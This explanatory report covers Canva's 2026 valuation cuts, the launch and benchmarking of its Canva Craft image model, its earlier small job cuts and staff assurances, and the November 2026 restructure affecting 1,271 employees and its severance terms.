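Blackbird and Airtree, venture capital firms that have to tell their own investors what their holdings are worth, started from the price of the August 2025 employee share sale. State of AI reports that they commissioned outside assessments before cutting their valuations. Two large American fund managers, T. Rowe Price and Franklin Templeton, also lowered theirs.

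The internal valuation fell over a year. Oddly, it stood at US$38.9 billion when employees were selling shares at a price that valued Canva at US$42 billion. One possible reason is that independent valuers often price ordinary shares, the kind staff usually hold, below investors' shares, which tend to carry extra rights. Employees sell at the internal valuation, so shares worth US$100,000 at the old valuation would have been worth about US$80,000 at the new one.

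No one had bought or sold Canva shares at either of the new valuations. The closest thing to a market price came from Hiive, a broker of private companies' shares, which was reportedly offering Canva stock at a valuation of about US$30 billion. That is close to the internal figure and suggests that Blackbird and Airtree were still being fairly generous. Rick Baker of Blackbird defended Canva by pointing to the 90% fall in the cost of serving AI, which he said would let the company afford to offer AI widely.

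The lower valuations came as Canva's plans to list its shares were slipping. According to State of AI, Blackbird had told its investors that Canva was ready to list on the Nasdaq in the second half of 2026. By August, Hernandez thought 2027 was more likely. IT Brief Australia reported that Canva might still list in the coming year or might wait, depending on market conditions, its financial results and the progress of its AI strategy.

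## Canva Craft, the image model released in October 2026

On 22 October 2026, eleven weeks after news broke of its forecast cut, Canva released Canva Craft, an image model it said it had designed and trained from scratch. A post on its official account called Craft its first frontier model built specifically for design. That is a loose use of "frontier", because Craft only makes pictures. AI 2.0 still needs other models to interpret requests, search the web and write text.

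Craft addressed one weakness of the AI 2.0 launch in April, when Canva's own image models were reportedly not ready and it had to rent other companies' models. If Craft's images are good enough, Canva can stop paying those companies for some of its most frequent requests.

### Planning a picture before drawing it

Most image models go straight from a written request to a picture, but Craft divides the work between two models. According to Song, a planning model turns the request into a plan that specifies which elements the picture needs, their size and position, which one should catch the eye first, and where any text belongs. A second model then draws the picture from that plan.

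Suppose a café owner asks for a square advertisement for iced coffee, with the headline "Cold Brew Friday" and room for a line telling people to order. The planning model has to work out that the picture needs a glass of coffee, a headline, a background and an empty space. Before any picture is generated, it might produce a layout with the glass on the right at two-thirds of the picture's height, a large headline at the upper left, and the lower left clear.

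The drawing model then fills in everything visible: the ice, the drops of water on the glass, a blurred counter behind it and the letters of the headline. It already has a place for each of them. A model that does everything at once has to settle the composition while painting the glass, and if it makes the glass too big, the headline has to fit into the remaining space.

Song, citing Open Magazine, says general image models often smear lettering, put objects in the wrong place, and alter parts of the picture the user wanted to keep when making small corrections. These faults matter more in an advertisement than in a picture made for fun. Canva said that planning first improves the lettering, makes the model follow instructions more closely and gives users more control.

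That is plausible, but the drawing model depends on a sensible plan. If the café owner asks for "space for a button", meaning something to click on, and the planning model produces a plan that includes a shirt button, the drawing model may put a well-drawn shirt button next to the coffee.

The plan should also make corrections easier. Canva says users can change individual elements without altering the rest of the composition (EconoTimes, *Canva Launches Craft Image Model That Plans Layouts Before Rendering*, 2026). If the café owner wants a smaller glass, Craft can in principle shrink it without moving the headline. Canva said more advanced editing features would come later, so the first release presumably did not handle every such request well.

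### Size, languages and editable layers

Craft makes pictures at up to 2K resolution, which usually means about 2,000 pixels along a side. A square picture of that size has about 4 million pixels, which is plenty for a phone screen, a slide or a small flyer. An A4 poster at normal print quality needs a little over twice as many, so the picture would have to be enlarged. The resulting blur tends to show first in lettering, because its edges should be sharp.

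Users can choose from more than 30 aspect ratios, the proportions of width to height. The planning stage should help because a good layout for a square advertisement rarely works in a tall, narrow one. The headline might need to move from beside the glass to above it, since cropping the square would probably cut off one of them.

Craft can also write text in 55 languages. That figure doesn't measure how often it makes mistakes in each one, and users may not notice errors in a language they cannot read. A café owner in Sydney who asks for a Thai version of the advertisement would still need a Thai speaker to check it.

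Craft produces a flat picture, so a user who wants to edit its parts has to run it through Magic Layers. For the café's picture, Magic Layers would have to cut the glass out of the background, recognise the headline, find a similar font and reset the words as editable text. It would also have to fill in the part of the counter hidden behind the glass.

Once the headline is live text, it stays sharp at any size, which solves part of the printing problem. The glass is harder to handle because part of the old background shows through it, which may look wrong when the owner moves the glass elsewhere.

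Craft is a roundabout way to get an editable design, because it plans separate elements and merges them into one picture, and Magic Layers then has to find them again. The Canva Design Model, which Canva launched a year earlier, keeps the parts separate from the start. Craft makes more sense for a design that is mostly a picture, such as the coffee advertisement, than for something like a price list.

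### What Craft learned from

Canva said it trained Craft on millions of templates that people had made for its design library, including posters, menus, presentations, infographics and social media posts. Unlike photographs of objects, these templates contain designers' decisions, such as how large the prices on a café menu should be and how much space to leave between the items.

EconoTimes describes these examples as designed materials rather than photographs. Craft's training data must still have included some photographs, because many templates contain them. Training an image model usually takes hundreds of millions of pictures or more, so Canva may have used other material as well as the templates.

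After the main training, Canva used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of examples chosen to show the desired results. In reinforcement learning, the model makes pictures, a person or another program scores them, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring results more likely. For a coffee advertisement, the score might depend on whether the headline is spelled correctly and the glass is where the user asked for it.

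Professional designers gave feedback during this work. Song reports that designers and researchers also judged more than 25,000 pairs of images, each comparing Craft with a leading rival. If Canva spread the comparisons evenly over ten rivals, it would have 2,500 for each, enough to measure Craft's win rate to within about two percentage points. But the number of comparisons doesn't show how often Craft won, and Canva's staff may have known which qualities the company hoped to see.

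EconoTimes calls the templates that Craft relies on "human-created" but does not report whether their makers consented to this use or what Canva paid them. Sacra's *Canva's AI-Enabled Template Moat* explains that designers in Canva's Template Creator programme earn royalties based on how much people use their templates. A separate US$200 million fund, which Canva set up in 2023, pays designers who let the company train AI on their work. A designer could therefore receive royalties without having agreed to AI training.

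Craft may also reduce those royalties. A café owner who once used an iced coffee template, earning its designer a small payment, can now ask Craft for a new picture instead. Sacra describes the template library as a loop in which more users bring more potential royalties, which encourage designers to contribute more templates. If people switch from templates to Craft, designers have less reason to add the kind of work that Canva trained it on. Canva could offset this by paying designers more to train on their work.

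### The DesignArena ranking

Canva's main public evidence of Craft's quality was the model's ranking on DesignArena, a website where the public compares AI-generated designs. Canva said Craft entered the site's image-generation ranking in fourth place among models, and that the company's research arm rose to second among labs, behind OpenAI. If a lab's place depends on its best model, the three models above Craft were all OpenAI's.

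A ranking like this starts with pairs of pictures. Two models receive the same request, and a voter picks the better result, ideally without knowing which model made it. A program then turns thousands of these votes into a rating for each model. Many such rankings use a formula from chess, in which the chance that model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400)).

If A has 1,200 points and B has 1,100, voters should prefer A about 64% of the time. In the simplest version, a win for A adds points to its rating and takes the same number from B's. An unexpected win moves the ratings more than an expected one. The ratings let the site rank two models that voters have never compared directly, as long as both have competed against some of the same models.

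The ranking can exaggerate small differences between models. A lead of 20 points means winning only about 53% of votes, and it takes roughly 1,200 direct comparisons to distinguish that from an even split with reasonable confidence. A new model's rank is especially uncertain because it has few votes at first. Its rank can also fall without the model getting worse, because rivals keep releasing new ones. Canva's figures describe Craft's debut and are a poor guide to its rank a few months later.

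Craft ranked first of 87 models for people and portraits, first of 85 for landscapes and nature, second for abstract images and patterns, and fourth for products. These results are good but a little odd for a model built for design, because none of the four categories is mainly about posters, menus or lettering, where planning the layout should help most.

JJ Fiasson, the Leonardo.Ai co-founder who now leads generative AI at Canva, told reporters that Craft excelled at work where the layout and text had to be perfect, and that it also produced people and landscapes of remarkable quality. News outlets emphasized different claims. Europa Press' *Canva introduce su propio modelo de generación de imágenes* (2026) put "hyperrealistic" results in its headline, while Mirchandani's *Canva enters the AI image generation race with Craft* (2026) presented the model as a move beyond pretty pictures.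 The category results support Fiasson's claim about people and landscapes better than his claim about layout.

Votes also miss much of what a business needs. A voter choosing between two coffee advertisements doesn't pay for either and may not notice that one took five times longer to make. The voter also doesn't have to add the café's logo, get a manager's approval or change the price later. Open Magazine cautioned readers to treat the rankings as the company's claims, not as a universal measure of AI ability. The rankings are still useful evidence that Craft's pictures could compete with those of the models Canva had been renting.

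Second place is a weak selling point for users tempted by ChatGPT, though, because OpenAI's image models ranked higher and anyone who already pays for ChatGPT can generate images there without another subscription. Canva has a better chance of keeping people who want to edit their images afterwards, but they could already use Magic Layers to edit images from ChatGPT.

### What Canva said about cost and speed

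Canva said Craft would give it more control over quality, speed and cost, but the launch coverage included no figure from the company for the saving. Torres (2026), in *Canva Craft*, reviewed reports by The Verge and TechCrunch and found a promise of better performance at lower cost, but no prices, speed comparisons or benchmark scores. In April, Canva had published precise multiples for three older models. It may have become more cautious after its AI bill, or it may have had smaller gains to report, since Craft plans each picture before making it, which adds work.

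How much Craft saves depends on which model it replaces. In the earlier example, a rented model costs 3 cents a picture. A Canva model that is 30 times cheaper, as the company claimed for Lucid Origin, would cost 0.1 cents. If Craft cost 1 cent, Canva would save 2 cents a picture when Craft replaced the rented model, but pay 0.9 cents more when it replaced Lucid Origin. If Canva had split its pictures equally between the two, moving all of them to Craft would cut the image bill by about 35%.

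Canva put Craft into Dream Lab, which had launched on Phoenix, a model Canva already owned. Any requests that Craft took over from Phoenix were therefore probably cheap already. The larger savings would come from AI 2.0, if Craft could do work there that Canva had been sending to outside image models.

Canva is also developing two faster versions to reduce the cost of each picture. Kuon (2026), writing for the Japanese site Media Innovation, identifies them as Craft-fast and Craft-ultrafast. EconoTimes reports that they use model distillation and a custom inference engine, and that Canva had not announced release dates.

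In distillation, engineers train a smaller or faster model to imitate the output of a larger one. For example, they might use an image model that removes noise in 40 steps to train another that produces a similar image in four. An inference engine is the software that runs a trained model on the chips, and a better one can generate more images on the same machines. Both methods can save a lot of money, although distillation often reduces quality somewhat, especially in fine details such as small lettering.

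The planning stage limits how much Canva can save. If planning were a fifth of the cost of a picture and drawing the rest, making only the drawing ten times cheaper would reduce the total to 28% of its old level, not 10%. To cut the cost much further, Canva would also need a cheaper planning model or would have to skip planning for simple requests.

According to Song's summary, Startup Daily pointed out that developing models and paying for computing remain large expenses even when a company owns the resulting model. It also described a 2026 scheme called seat cycling, in which fraudsters exploited the link between Canva and Leonardo accounts to obtain free AI tokens and resell them. A cheaper model reduces the loss from each stolen token but doesn't stop the theft, so Canva still has to put some effort into deciding who gets free tokens for as long as it offers them.

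### Where people can use Craft

Canva made Craft available to its users worldwide through Dream Lab, its image generator. It also opened the model to outside developers through a public API, which lets other companies' software send requests to Craft. A food-delivery app, for example, could use it to generate pictures of menu items. This makes Canva a model supplier that competes with companies whose models it rents.

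Canva said it would soon connect Craft to AI assistants through its MCP (Model Context Protocol) server. MCP is a common standard that lets assistants use outside tools. The café owner could then ask a chatbot for the coffee advertisement, and Craft would generate it. Canva would gain users who never open its website, but it would have to pay for the computing, and the chatbot company would keep the main relationship with the customer.

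Canva still depended on other companies' models after it released Craft. It had used image models from OpenAI, Google and Black Forest Labs alongside its own since 2024, and EconoTimes reports no plan to drop them. Dropping them at once would be odd, since some users will prefer a rival's pictures for certain jobs. Canva can reduce its bill by using Craft for most requests and the rented models for those Craft handles badly.

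### In what sense Craft was the first

Canva called Craft its first image-generation model, although it already owned two others, Phoenix and Lucid Origin. Phoenix had powered Dream Lab since October 2024. Canva also offered Lucid Origin, and in April 2026 it included that model among its own when it advertised how cheap they were. When Canva launched the Design Model in October 2025, The Letter Two noted that this was the company's first design model but not its first model of any kind.

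It is fair to call Craft Canva's first image model if that means the first one Canva developed from scratch under its own name, since Phoenix and Lucid Origin came to it through Leonardo. Some headlines went further. *Canva launches Craft* (Hale, 2026) described it as Canva's first publicly available image-generation model, which is hard to reconcile with Dream Lab having been available for two years.

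Even the narrower claim depends heavily on Canva's purchase of Leonardo. The Thai news site posttoday, in *Canva เปิดตัว Canva Craft* (2026), reports that Canva's researchers developed Craft with Leonardo's team, and Fiasson, the executive who presented it, co-founded Leonardo. Canva had been paying for an image research group since 2024, so it did not have to build one from nothing in the eleven weeks after its forecast cut. Work on Craft very probably began before the AI bill became public.

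## Job cuts and assurances before November 2026

Canva cut small numbers of jobs at least twice before the restructure. When staff worried about larger cuts, the company said it planned none. These episodes provide some evidence about whether AI was already replacing people at Canva, but much of the reporting relies on unnamed employees.

### The technical writers

On Friday 28 March 2025, Canva reportedly made ten of its 12 technical writers redundant. Technical writers produce guides and manuals for customers and staff. The date comes from Startup Daily's *Generating your AI grave?* (2025), which reported on 3 April that the cuts had happened "last Friday". On LinkedIn, several of the writers and Vikram Goyal, the head of technical writing, listed their jobs as ending in March. City AM's *Canva’s AI gambit rekindles the human cost debate* puts the cuts in April, when the news came out.

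At a staff meeting about nine months earlier, Canva's founders had told employees to use AI wherever they could. Employees told the Australian Financial Review anonymously that they had done so, and that Canva had assured them its growing use of AI would not lead to layoffs.

Canva said it was "empowering engineers to take greater ownership of documentation while incorporating new tools". Startup Daily asked whether those tools were AI models and reported that Canva did not reply. Canva's statement at the time did not mention AI, though City AM later presented AI as part of the company's explanation.

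AI probably played some part. An engineer who has just finished a feature can give the code to a language model, get a draft of the manual within a minute and correct the mistakes. But Canva could also have managed without AI. Ten writers work about 17,500 hours a year between them, which is about nine hours each if shared equally among 2,000 engineers. The redundancies therefore don't prove that AI could do a technical writer's job.

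The assurance to staff was also narrower than it may have sounded. Canva had reportedly promised that people would not lose their jobs because of AI, which did not rule out redundancies for other reasons. By attributing the redundancies to a change in how engineers work, the company could say it had kept its word, even though the writers had lost their jobs after doing what it asked.

According to ChannelNews' *Canva Lays Off Technical Writers Amid AI Push*, Canva offered the writers career coaching and at least six months' pay. It would offer the same minimum pay in November 2026. Some insiders insisted the company was not trying to save money. Canva also said it aimed to find the writers other roles where possible. Its executive Amy Schultz told Fortune (2023) that it had set up a team called Pathways in 2022 to help staff move between jobs, but it is unclear whether any of the ten writers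 found a new post this way.

### Leonardo.Ai's video unit

The Australian later reported that Canva had "quietly benched" the AI video unit at Leonardo.Ai, the start-up it had bought in 2024. The newspaper said staff expected "many if not most" of them to lose their jobs in a shake-out. Its sources at Leonardo's North Sydney office said Obrecht had told staff on a video call the week before that jobs might be lost.

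This probably happened in late 2025 or early 2026. The best clue is ontargetish's *Canva denies Leonardo AI job cuts, says no redundancies planned*, a short secondhand account that mentions Canva's October 2025 product launch and is written as if 2025 were the current year.

Canva rejected The Australian's account. Lachlan Andrews, its head of corporate and internal communications, said "no job losses were discussed or communicated to the team", according to Capital Brief's *Canva rules out job cuts as part of Leonardo AI integration*. Canva said it was speeding up a planned integration of Leonardo, not retreating from AI video.

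The two sides contradict each other about what Obrecht said on the call, but their accounts of the reorganisation are easier to reconcile. According to ontargetish's account of The Australian's report, some of Leonardo's 150 staff would move into matching AI work at Canva, while others would have to look at different positions inside the company. Canva could describe that as an integration without redundancies, but someone whose job was ending and who did not yet have another could reasonably hear it as a warning.

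Canva kept working on AI video. In April 2026 it advertised I2V, its image-to-video model, although its video models were reportedly not ready for the launch of Canva AI 2.0. It is unclear whether the old video unit worked on I2V, or whether it still existed as a team.

More is known about what happened to Leonardo's image researchers. Some of them helped develop Canva Craft, and co-founder JJ Fiasson now leads generative AI at Canva. This supports Canva's description of an integration, at least for part of the team. But by April 2026 Canva's whole research group had only a little over 120 people, some of whom had probably never worked at Leonardo. So perhaps 30 or more of Leonardo's 150 staff were working on its separate product, working elsewhere in Canva, or no longer at the company.

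### Obrecht's "new bar"

A few months later, Obrecht alarmed the rest of the company with a Slack message linking to a viral post that counted 73 product releases by Anthropic in 52 days. "This is the new bar," he wrote, according to Capital Brief's *‘This is a new bar’*. He warned that Canva could not compete unless it worked as fast. He attached a screenshot of a Google search that put Anthropic's workforce at 2,300 to 2,500, with the figure highlighted. Canva employed about 5,000 people.

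The 52 days fell in February and March 2026, so they ended on 24 March at the earliest. Obrecht therefore probably wrote the message in late March or early April, shortly before Canva AI 2.0 launched.

The quoted parts of the message do not call for job cuts, but staff took the message to mean that half as many people could do the same work. The release figures encouraged that reading, because Canva would have needed about 150 releases in the same 52 days to match Anthropic's releases per employee. Software workers were also harder to reassure that month. Atlassian, another Sydney software company, cut 1,600 jobs in March, according to Human Resources Director's *Canva job cuts affect 1,271 roles in first redundancy round* (2026).

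The comparison was a poor measure of productivity. Counting releases can give a major product and a small change the same weight, and a headcount from a search page may be badly out of date for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Obrecht may only have wanted people to work faster, but he could have made that point without the headcount.

Obrecht deleted the message within hours, after feedback from staff. By then the fear had spread to Blind, a website where employees discuss their companies anonymously. A Blind spokesperson told Capital Brief that Canva's employees felt nervous and underappreciated, though people who post there are probably unhappier than their colleagues. The reaction was strong enough for Perkins to post her own message saying things were going well. A Canva spokesperson said there were no plans for layoffs.

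Canva announced the restructure about seven months later. The spokesperson may still have been telling the truth, since a company can have no plans in March and make some by November. Perkins told staff in November that she had reached her decision "after months of thinking", so she could have started after the forecast cut in August or well before it. Her own assurance to staff that things were going well looks weaker, because Canva's annualised revenue was reportedly flat all year. Growth may already have stalled when she spoke, although she may not yet have seen it in the figures.

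### The finance jobs

Canva also reportedly cut more than 30 finance jobs in 2026. Information Age's *Canva cuts jobs in major restructure affecting 1,200 staff* (2026), published on the day of the restructure, dates these cuts only to "earlier this year", so they could have come before or after the Slack message.

The finance cuts are awkward for Canva whether they came before or after it said it had no plans for layoffs. If they came before, Canva had just cut a group of jobs when it gave that assurance. If they came after, it cut jobs less than seven months after giving the assurance, even before the restructure. Canva may have used "layoffs" to mean cuts across the whole company, but that would not have reassured employees in a small department much.

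The report gives no reason for the cuts. Canva's finance teams were using AI by May 2026, when they ran workshops on "keeping humans in the loop", meaning that people check what the software does. This does not show that AI had taken over those 30 jobs. Canva could also have moved the work to another team or an outside firm.

The cuts were too small to offset much of Canva's AI spending, which was roughly US$400 million a year on infrastructure and outside models. If each of the ten writers and 30 finance employees cost Canva US$150,000 a year, removing all 40 jobs would save US$6 million a year, enough to cover about five days of that spending.

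### Slower hiring

A company can use AI to reduce its workforce without any redundancies by automating some tasks and then hiring fewer people. Jennie Rogerson, Canva's chief people officer, described a small example of the first step in The Age's *Aussie Tech Giant Pauses Work, Devotes Entire Week to AI* (2026). AI now answered most of the questions staff used to send her team about how they could spend their wellness allowance, and the people who used to answer them were doing other work. She offered this as evidence that AI had moved people to new work rather than replacing them. That is good for those employees, but Canva may then need to hire fewer people for the work they moved to.

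Canva's hiring slowed after its workforce grew from 1,000 to 4,000 during the pandemic. In 2024 and 2025 it became more selective about replacing people who left. For almost every new role, it asked whether the hire would bring skills it lacked or leadership in a new area. Rogerson said the slowdown came from discipline and had nothing to do with AI displacing people. The slowdown was fairly gentle at first, since Canva reportedly still added 1,000 people in 2024.

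Obrecht later said at Sunrise, an event run by Canva's investor Blackbird, that headcount growth would fall to 5%, from 50% in earlier years. For a workforce of 5,300, 5% growth means adding 265 people in a year. Canva was raising the standard it expected in each specialty, and Obrecht described how it now grades its engineers on their use of AI. Capital Brief's *As AI layoffs ravage tech, Cliff Obrecht explains what it takes* reports that the scale has seven levels, from basic code completion, in which software suggests the next lines of a program, to "running a team of agents autonomously 24/7".

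Obrecht expected engineers to produce more with AI, but Canva was not shrinking. At one point it was advertising more than 300 jobs in product, AI, sales to large companies and overseas teams, according to Capital Brief's *Canva bucks tech employment slowdown with 'intentional' global hiring spree*. The Age put the workforce at 5,300 in May 2026. The 1,271 people affected in November were 22% of staff, which implies a total of about 5,800. The two counts may not cover the same people, and some of the increase may have come from acquisitions. Still, Canva seems to have had more employees just before the restructure than in May, which suggests that AI had not been steadily replacing its staff over those months.

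### Two senior departures

Two of Canva's senior technical and design leaders also announced in 2026 that they were leaving. Andrew Green, the head of design, announced his departure in April, less than a week after Canva AI 2.0 launched. He had joined in October 2018. Clune reports that Green planned to be a full-time parent, work on creative projects and stay on as an adviser.

Brendan Humphreys, chief technology officer since September 2024, announced his departure around 1 May. He had joined in 2014, when Canva had a dozen employees. He said he needed a break after 28 years in the industry. Raptor Group's *Canva’s CTO steps down after 12 years* gives 19 June as his last day in the role, after which he too would become an adviser.

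Canva gave Humphreys's deputy, Simon Newton, the title "head of technology" and responsibility for the global technology organisation, according to SmartCompany's *Canva CTO to Step Down After 12 Years Amid AI Push* (2026). Canva did not appoint a new chief technology officer. Newton had previously led Canva's platform organisation and worked at Google and Uber.

No evidence links these departures to the change in strategy, the AI bill or the later job cuts. Both men gave ordinary personal reasons and kept a connection with the company. Canva had also just completed a two-year rebuild, and people often wait until a big project is finished before they leave.

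### Whether November brought the first job cuts

The Information's *Canva Lays Off Workers After AI Rollout Problems* and Stan both call the November restructure Canva's first round of job cuts since its founding in 2013. Human Resources Director calls it the first redundancy round in the company's history. But in 2025, ChannelNews had already described the loss of the ten technical writers as Canva's "first known round of redundancies".

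Taken literally, the November claim is wrong. Even without counting the finance jobs, Canva had made people redundant in 2025, as a spokesperson confirmed. The claim is accurate if a "round" means cuts across much of the company at the same time. The earlier cuts affected two specialist groups and totalled about 40 jobs, less than 1% of the workforce, while in November Canva reorganised several large parts of the company at once. It did not say how many of the 1,271 affected staff would lose their jobs, but even one in ten would be about three times the total of the two earlier cuts.

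The Age was more careful in May, when it wrote that Canva was one of the few software companies to have avoided "major layoffs" entirely. That was true at the time and consistent with the job cuts among technical writers.

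## What Canva announced on 4 November 2026

On Wednesday 4 November 2026, Perkins told staff in a written note that a restructure would affect 1,271 people. Canva could no longer say it had avoided major layoffs. It published the note in its newsroom as a "team update". American outlets date the note to Tuesday 3 November because it was still Tuesday in the United States.

Perkins called 2026 the company's "hardest year yet" and told those affected that she was "deeply sorry", Information Age reported. She wrote that small changes would not be enough and that Canva had to "refound" itself, by which she meant going back to small teams that make their own decisions. The rest of the note covered the new organisation, where people would work and what departing staff would get.

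### How many people would lose their jobs

The 1,271 affected staff made up 22% of the workforce, which implies a total of about 5,780. Because the 22% is rounded, the true total could be from about 5,650 to 5,910.

Some of the 1,271 would lose their jobs, some would stay in changed roles, and some would have to decide whether to move to what Perkins called "centralized hubs". Canva did not say how many people were in each group, and would not confirm a number when Information Age asked how many would lose their jobs. According to *Canva exit package praised as tech company announces layoffs* (Greenwood, 2026), the company had also published no breakdown by job title, department or country.

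The 22% includes staff who were asked to relocate or whose roles changed, so it is wrong to say that Canva laid off 22% of its staff. If half of the affected staff lost their jobs, the cut would be about 635 people, or 11% of the workforce; if a quarter did, it would be about 320. Hinchliffe wrote the next day that Canva had laid off or asked to relocate 22% of its workforce, which is closer but leaves out the people whose roles changed.

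Canva could not give a final figure because it did not know how many people would agree to move. If, for example, it asked 300 people to relocate and had no other work for the 100 who refused, another 100 jobs would go weeks or months after the announcement. But Canva was about to invite people to individual meetings about their futures, so it must have had a good idea of how many jobs it was cutting immediately. Other companies have given more detail. Human Resources Director reports that 480 of the 1,600 jobs Atlassian cut in March were in Australia.

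Official records may eventually narrow the range. Employers in the United States must file public notices of large layoffs, usually with a count for each site, though a small office can fall below the threshold. British companies state their average number of employees in their annual accounts. Canva's Australian accounts should show what it spent on staff, but it lodged its 2024 accounts about eleven months late.

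### One product organisation

In the largest structural change, Canva merged its Product, Growth and Platform teams into a single Product Org. At most software companies, product teams build the features people use, growth teams try to turn visitors into regular users and subscribers, and platform teams run shared systems such as storage and billing. Canva may have divided the work somewhat differently.

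The case for merging them is easiest to see with a small example. Suppose Canva wants to offer a subscription to someone who has just used up their free AI credits while making a presentation. A product team owns the presentation editor, a growth team owns the offer, and a platform team owns the systems that count credits and take payment. If each team has its own managers and quarterly plan, a change that takes a week to build can wait months until all three have time for it. In a merged organisation, one team can in principle do the whole job.

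Perkins wrote that Canva wanted to spend more time building and "less time navigating how work gets done". She also said the company had tried many ways of reducing complexity in recent years. Those attempts evidently hadn't worked well enough, which helps to explain why she chose something so drastic but is also a reason for caution. A merger on paper won't reduce anyone's backlog if the same people still need each other's approval.

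The note described two further changes. One was "reducing subspecialisation", by which Perkins meant having fewer people who do only one narrow kind of work. The Straits Times' *Canva announces layoffs, job changes for about 22% of workforce* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes the result as fewer niche specialisations. For instance, a designer who had worked only on animation might now have to design whole features, and a team that needed four specialists might need two or three people with broader skills.

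By "collapsing layers", she meant fewer levels of management between the founders and the people doing the work. If every manager at a company of 5,780 people has six direct reports, the company needs about 960 managers. If each has nine, it needs about 640. That moderate change in team size would alter or remove about 320 jobs, a quarter of the number Canva gave. This is a rough calculation, because Canva has not published its real ratios, and a manager who loses a team may keep a job as an engineer or designer.

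Neither Greenwood nor The Straits Times says who would run the Product Org. Adams, as chief product officer, is the obvious candidate. The merger would probably also change the job of Simon Newton, the head of technology, who used to lead the Platform organisation.

### The roles and products involved

Perkins described types of work more than she named teams, so her note gives only a general idea of who was at risk.

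| Group | What Canva announced | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Product, Growth and Platform | A merger into one organisation | How many jobs each would lose |
| Narrow specialists | Fewer such roles, with broader jobs instead | Which specialisms |
| Managers | Fewer layers | How many would leave or take other roles |
| People with overlapping duties | Combined responsibilities | Which departments |
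| Product teams outside Sydney | Sydney as the main base for more of them | Which teams and offices |

The last two rows could apply to almost any employee. Duties often overlap when three organisations merge and each has its own analysts, planners and support staff, so the merger probably created many of the overlaps that Canva then wanted to remove.

The restructure's effect on particular products is even less clear. Canva owns Leonardo.Ai and Affinity, a set of programs for professional designers that it acquired in 2024 along with a company based in Nottingham, England. The reports by Greenwood, Human Resources Director, The Straits Times and Xinhua do not list either product as cut, kept or moved, and they do not single out marketing, customer support or the AI research group.

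Canva said Sydney would become the main base for "more" product teams. This could be difficult for Affinity if many of its developers still work in England, though the wording leaves room for exceptions. Leonardo.Ai's office is already in Sydney, so its staff had less reason to worry about location than about overlap with Canva's own teams, which were already taking over Leonardo's AI work.

Canva's AI research group had a little over 120 people in April, so even if the restructure had affected all of them, they would have made up less than a tenth of the 1,271 people affected. Deep cuts to the group would be surprising, because the restructure would set Canva up to build AI products, according to an Australian Broadcasting Corporation report cited by Xinhua.

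Greenwood reports that in the week before the announcement Canva introduced Canva Brush, a model that understands and edits designs. Canva said Brush was up to 69% faster than its previous design agent on general editing tasks and 46% cheaper per task. This saving is much smaller than the 17-fold to 30-fold cost reductions Canva advertised in April, but those were comparisons with other companies' frontier models, whereas Brush was replacing Canva's own earlier system.

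### Moving people to Sydney

Canva had staff in 37 countries. Perkins wrote that this had brought the company talent but made it harder to get the right people together to solve complex problems. She wanted Sydney to be the main home for more product teams and some other specialists, and Canva would ask some people to move.

Time zones are a large part of the difficulty. In November, Sydney is 11 hours ahead of London, so colleagues in the two cities who both work from nine to five never overlap. Someone in Austin, Texas, shares one working hour a day with Sydney, and someone in Manila shares five. A question that would take five minutes in person can take a day if the other person is asleep, and a design that needs several rounds of comments can take a week.

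Bringing a team together in Sydney would solve that problem but create some difficulties for its members. An employee in London who accepts has to get an Australian visa, move any family and perhaps help a partner find a new job. The employee would also be relocating for a company that has just announced its first large job cuts. Canva promised "comprehensive support" and acknowledged that relocating was a big decision. The published accounts do not include the amount of money it would offer or the time people had to decide.

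They also don't say what would happen to someone who refused. Canva might find the person other work locally, or might treat the job as redundant and pay the leaving terms. If refusing leads to a redundancy payment of six months' salary, the employee can choose between moving and leaving with some security. If it counts as resignation, the employee could end up with much less, though employment law in many countries would limit Canva's freedom to treat a refusal to move abroad that way.

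Perkins wrote of hubs in the plural, so Canva may have wanted to bring scattered staff together in some of its other large offices as well as Sydney. This would be easier for many people, such as those moving within one country, but smaller offices would lose staff even if Canva didn't formally close them.

### Two to three days in the office

Canva expected most of its hybrid staff to come to their local office two to three days a week from January 2027. The 1,271 staff (22%) counted as affected did not include those subject only to this rule, which probably applied to far more people.

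This reversed a policy that had helped Canva spread out. McGlauflin and Abrams (2023) reported in Fortune that the company had chosen not to require most employees to return to the office after the pandemic, except those whose work had to be done there, such as kitchen staff. It opened offices in Austin, London and Melbourne that year, which gave it eight offices and seven co-working spaces. People who joined in those years could reasonably have chosen where to live assuming that Canva would rarely need them to travel in.

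Two to three days a week in the office is a mild requirement by the standards of large employers, some of which want people in all week. It is hardest on someone who lives two hours from the nearest office and now has to travel eight to 12 hours a week. Some of those people may leave, and they would not be counted in the restructure and might not receive the leaving terms.

The rule also does less than the relocations to solve the problem Perkins described. A team split between London and Sydney is still 11 hours apart, however often its members go to the office. Office days help mainly when the people who need to talk are in the same city, so Canva would get more out of the rule if many of its staff agreed to move.

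### What departing staff would receive

Everyone leaving would get at least six months' salary wherever they worked, the same minimum Canva had reportedly offered its technical writers in 2025. That minimum included any payments the law already required, so the amount Canva added beyond them varied a lot from person to person.

In Australia, for example, the National Employment Standards set the legal minimum for most employees. The table gives the minimum notice and redundancy pay for a person under 45, and the number of weeks Canva would have to add to reach 26 weeks, or six months.

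| Length of service | Legal notice | Legal redundancy pay | Canva's addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 week | None | 25 weeks |
| 18 months | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 20 weeks |
| 3½ years | 3 weeks | 7 weeks | 16 weeks |
| 5½ years | 4 weeks | 10 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 9½ years | 4 weeks | 16 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 12 years | 4 weeks | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |

The offer was therefore most generous to recent hires, relative to the legal minimum. An Australian who had joined six months earlier would get 26 times the minimum, while someone with nine and a half years at the company would get only 30% more than the minimum. The words "at least" allowed Canva to pay long-serving staff more, but the published reports give no scale for extra pay. If Canva also counted unused holiday as a legal entitlement, it would be adding even less to what the law required.

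In some countries, the law alone would require a payment of more than six months' pay. Philippine law, for instance, gives a redundant employee a month's pay for each year of service, so someone who had worked in Canva's Manila office for eight years could claim eight months' pay.

If the departing employees earned an average of US$120,000 a year, Canva's offer of six months' pay would cost US$6 million for every 100 people. Because of these payments, cutting a job in November 2026 would save Canva almost no salary until about May 2027.

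Canva also removed the one-year "cliff" on shares for departing staff, which helped those who had been there less than a year. Technology companies often give employees shares that they earn gradually, but commonly hand over none until the person has worked there for a year. Under that rule, a new employee due 4,800 shares over four years, or 100 a month, would get nothing if they lost their job after ten months. If Canva's scheme worked this way, the same person would keep 1,000 shares without the cliff.

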